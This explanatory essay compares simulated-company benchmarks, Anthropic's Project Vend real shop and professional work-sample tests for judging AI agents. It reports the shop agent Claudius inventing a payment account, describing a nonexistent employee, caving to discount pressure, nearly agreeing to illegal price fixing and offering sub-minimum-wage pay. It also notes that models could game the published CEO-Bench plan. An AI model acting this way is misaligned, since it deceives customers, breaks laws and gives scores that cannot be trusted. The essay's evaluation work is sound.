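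Chen and colleagues leave out compliance, security and fundraising, and they reduce the product to one measure of quality because they found no reliable way to judge qualitative changes to it. Their agent also manages no staff. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates a startup that does have employees, along with a growing payroll and clients who act in bad faith. Only three of the 12 models tested consistently finished a simulated year with more than the initial $200,000.

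The two simulations may rank models differently. GLM-5 came second in YC-Bench with an average of $1.21 million, close behind Claude Opus 4.6, while the later GLM 5.1 went bankrupt in all three of its CEO-Bench runs. The versions and harnesses differ, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that all simulated companies measure the same ability to run a company.

Contamination could also become a problem, because the CEO-Bench paper gives the simulator's equations and the winning program's settings, including its prices and daily spending. A later model that had learned these in training could copy much of the plan and beat every model in the table without analysing any customers.

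### A real shop beside a simulated one

In Vending-Bench, a simpler simulation from the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business. In the second version, Fable 5 turned $500 into an average of about $5,700 over a simulated year, across five runs. Chen and colleagues point out that once an agent finds workable suppliers and products, its money grows fairly steadily through restocking and sales. They also avoided Vending-Bench's use of a language model to play a supplier, because such a supplier can reward an agent for promises that no real business would accept.

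IntuitionLabs reports that leading models such as Grok 4 earned thousands of dollars on average in Vending-Bench, compared with a human baseline of $844. But results varied between runs, and some runs ended in a "meltdown" as the agent's record of events grew long.

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Andon Labs tried the same kind of business for real, letting Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers in the office chat. The customers and their money were real, but Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

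The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Customers talked it into discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

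Some of this was predictable from Vending-Bench. The shop had a meltdown too, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist and then claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Routine tasks such as finding suppliers and noticing low stock went reasonably well in both the simulation and the shop.

Profits in a simulated vending business were a poor guide to whether real customers could get things from Claude just by asking. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to agree. A strategy game could also miss this weakness, because an agent playing against the built-in AI spends little time with people who want favours.

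The comparison is loose because it includes only one real shop, and Anthropic's staff tried to trick the agent running it. The models that IntuitionLabs names as high earners in the simulation also came from companies other than Anthropic, so these results don't show how well Vending-Bench scores predict a model's success in a real shop.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic gave Claudius a customer-tracking system and better web search, showed it what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic credits the compulsory checks with much of the improvement, but it changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so it can't separate their effects.

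It also added another agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new chief executive tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. The two agents ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses.

Claudius remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until a member of staff mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such deals. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic remarks that simulations "only get you so far". A simulator would have revealed these problems only if its designer had anticipated them.

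### Assignments that people have already done

Another way to make a test realistic is to collect work that somebody has paid for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI project, uses tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built from their own kind of work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The main result is a comparison of models' finished work with that of industry experts, and by late 2025 the best models were getting close to the experts' quality.

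Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected whole freelance projects instead, in areas such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After checking about 550 projects and adding some from elsewhere, they kept 240. Each includes a brief, the files needed for the job and the version a professional produced. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, longer than most of METR's tasks.

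Human graders compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. The best agent's rate in October 2025 was 2.5%, or about six projects.

The graders agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence that the graders would agree on which few projects had succeeded.

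Agents succeed so rarely that the automation rate barely distinguishes them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also have graders compare two agents' attempts at the same project and choose the one closer to success. These choices produce Elo ratings, with the professionals fixed at 1,000. On that scale, an automation rate of 2.5% puts an agent about 636 points below them.

In the same month, GDPval suggested that AI had nearly caught up with experts, and the Remote Labor Index suggested that it could do almost none of their work. Mazeika and colleagues, who built the Remote Labor Index, attribute the difference to the kinds of task. They say that GDPval covers tasks common to many professions, such as writing, searching the web and administration, while their own projects run from the brief to the finished product and involve much more design and media work. Both results can be right. A company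 that wants an agent to draft reports should care more about GDPval, and one that wants an animated advertisement should care more about the Remote Labor Index.

Newer tests use longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI test with projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but that doesn't show how either model compares with a professional. On a separate test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, the new model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. The main measure in a legal test gives a score of zero for any serious factual error, such as an invented citation, which is closer to how a law firm would judge the work than counting only successes.

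The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which scatters the information for multi-week projects across thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. Fable 5, the best model in June 2026, met every requirement on just 3% of tasks. This measure is strict, since an agent that met each of 20 independent requirements 84% of the time would also meet all of them on only 3% of tasks. But on 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones missed details that required combining several sources.

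Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work are useful because its staff know what they would accept from a colleague. In November, the models that fell short of that standard included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong notes are the two highest-ranked on Epoch's index of general capability. Even if such an index ranks models correctly, the top model may not be good enough for the work.

These tests cover one small research organization's work, so their results may not apply to a hospital or a shipping firm. But a hospital could use the same method with its own tasks and staff.

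### What finished projects can't show

These tests are what personnel psychologists call work samples, but designers usually pick work that can be done entirely from supplied files. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that needed contact with other people and made sure the brief and files contained enough information to do the job. Agents are therefore not penalized for never asking questions, although failing to ask is one of the most common weaknesses in other tests of agents.

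The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work whose results take time to appear, such as helping a website rise in search results. When a project ends on delivery, there is little delay between the work and its payoff. The index therefore excludes most of the waiting and asking that make Civilization interesting as a test.

Few work samples continue after delivery. Someone who maintains software for a year has to deal with the consequences of decisions made in the first month, while a freelancer who delivers a floor plan may never hear from the client again. Adversaries are also rare, since an agent working from a folder of old documents doesn't face a customer pushing for a discount.

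The selection of tasks can mislead too. The freelancers chose which of their finished projects to sell, so jobs that failed because the client kept changing their mind are probably missing.

Human graders are the main expense. Assuming half an hour per project, judging one agent on all 240 would take 120 hours, or three working weeks. GDPval offers an automated grader, which is much cheaper but may not agree with the experts. If tasks are published, later models may be trained on them. Patwardhan and colleagues released 220 of theirs, while Mazeika and colleagues keep all but ten private.

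### Control against realism

More realistic tests usually give researchers less control. In the CEO-Bench simulation, they could remove the competitors and leave everything else the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did much better, so competition accounts for much of the difficulty. Anthropic can't rerun the spring of 2025 at its real shop with a better model and the same customers, so it will never know how much of the shop's recovery came from the new model.

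Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) praises Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, and expects more tests of this kind, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of benchmarks. A dozen such cafés would show which mistakes agents keep making, even if no two cafés had the same customers.

A cheaper compromise is to use old records. A company could give an agent last year's customer accounts as they stood in January, let it request documents, and check whether it noticed the customers who left in June. This tests whether the agent looks for problems in real data months before the consequences appear. It can't show whether the agent would have kept those customers, because the records contain only what happened after the decisions people made.

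The costs in the table are model fees unless it says otherwise.

| Type of test | What researchers control | What it covers | What it costs | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy game, such as Civilization VI | Map, rivals and rules, with the option of replaying a saved position | Delayed payoffs, hidden information and rivals, but no customers or colleagues | $31 to $229 a game, with automatic scoring | Does the agent keep checking on threats and carry out its plans over hundreds of turns? |
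| Simulated company, such as CEO-Bench | Customers, competitors, chance events and length | Delayed payoffs, uncertain demand and data analysis, but only the problems a designer included | About $1 to $348 for a model's best run, with automatic scoring | Can the agent work out how an unfamiliar market behaves and invest accordingly? |
| Sample of real work, such as the Remote Labor Index | Instructions, files and the standard for comparison | Real documents and professional standards, but little waiting, asking or deceit | 4 cents to $31 a task in AA-Briefcase; often skilled graders as well | Is the agent's work on this kind of assignment good enough to use? |
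| Real trial, such as Project Vend | The agent's tools and permissions, and little else | Customers, mischief, the law and duties that continue for months | Months of staff time and any money the agent loses | What goes wrong that nobody thought to test? |
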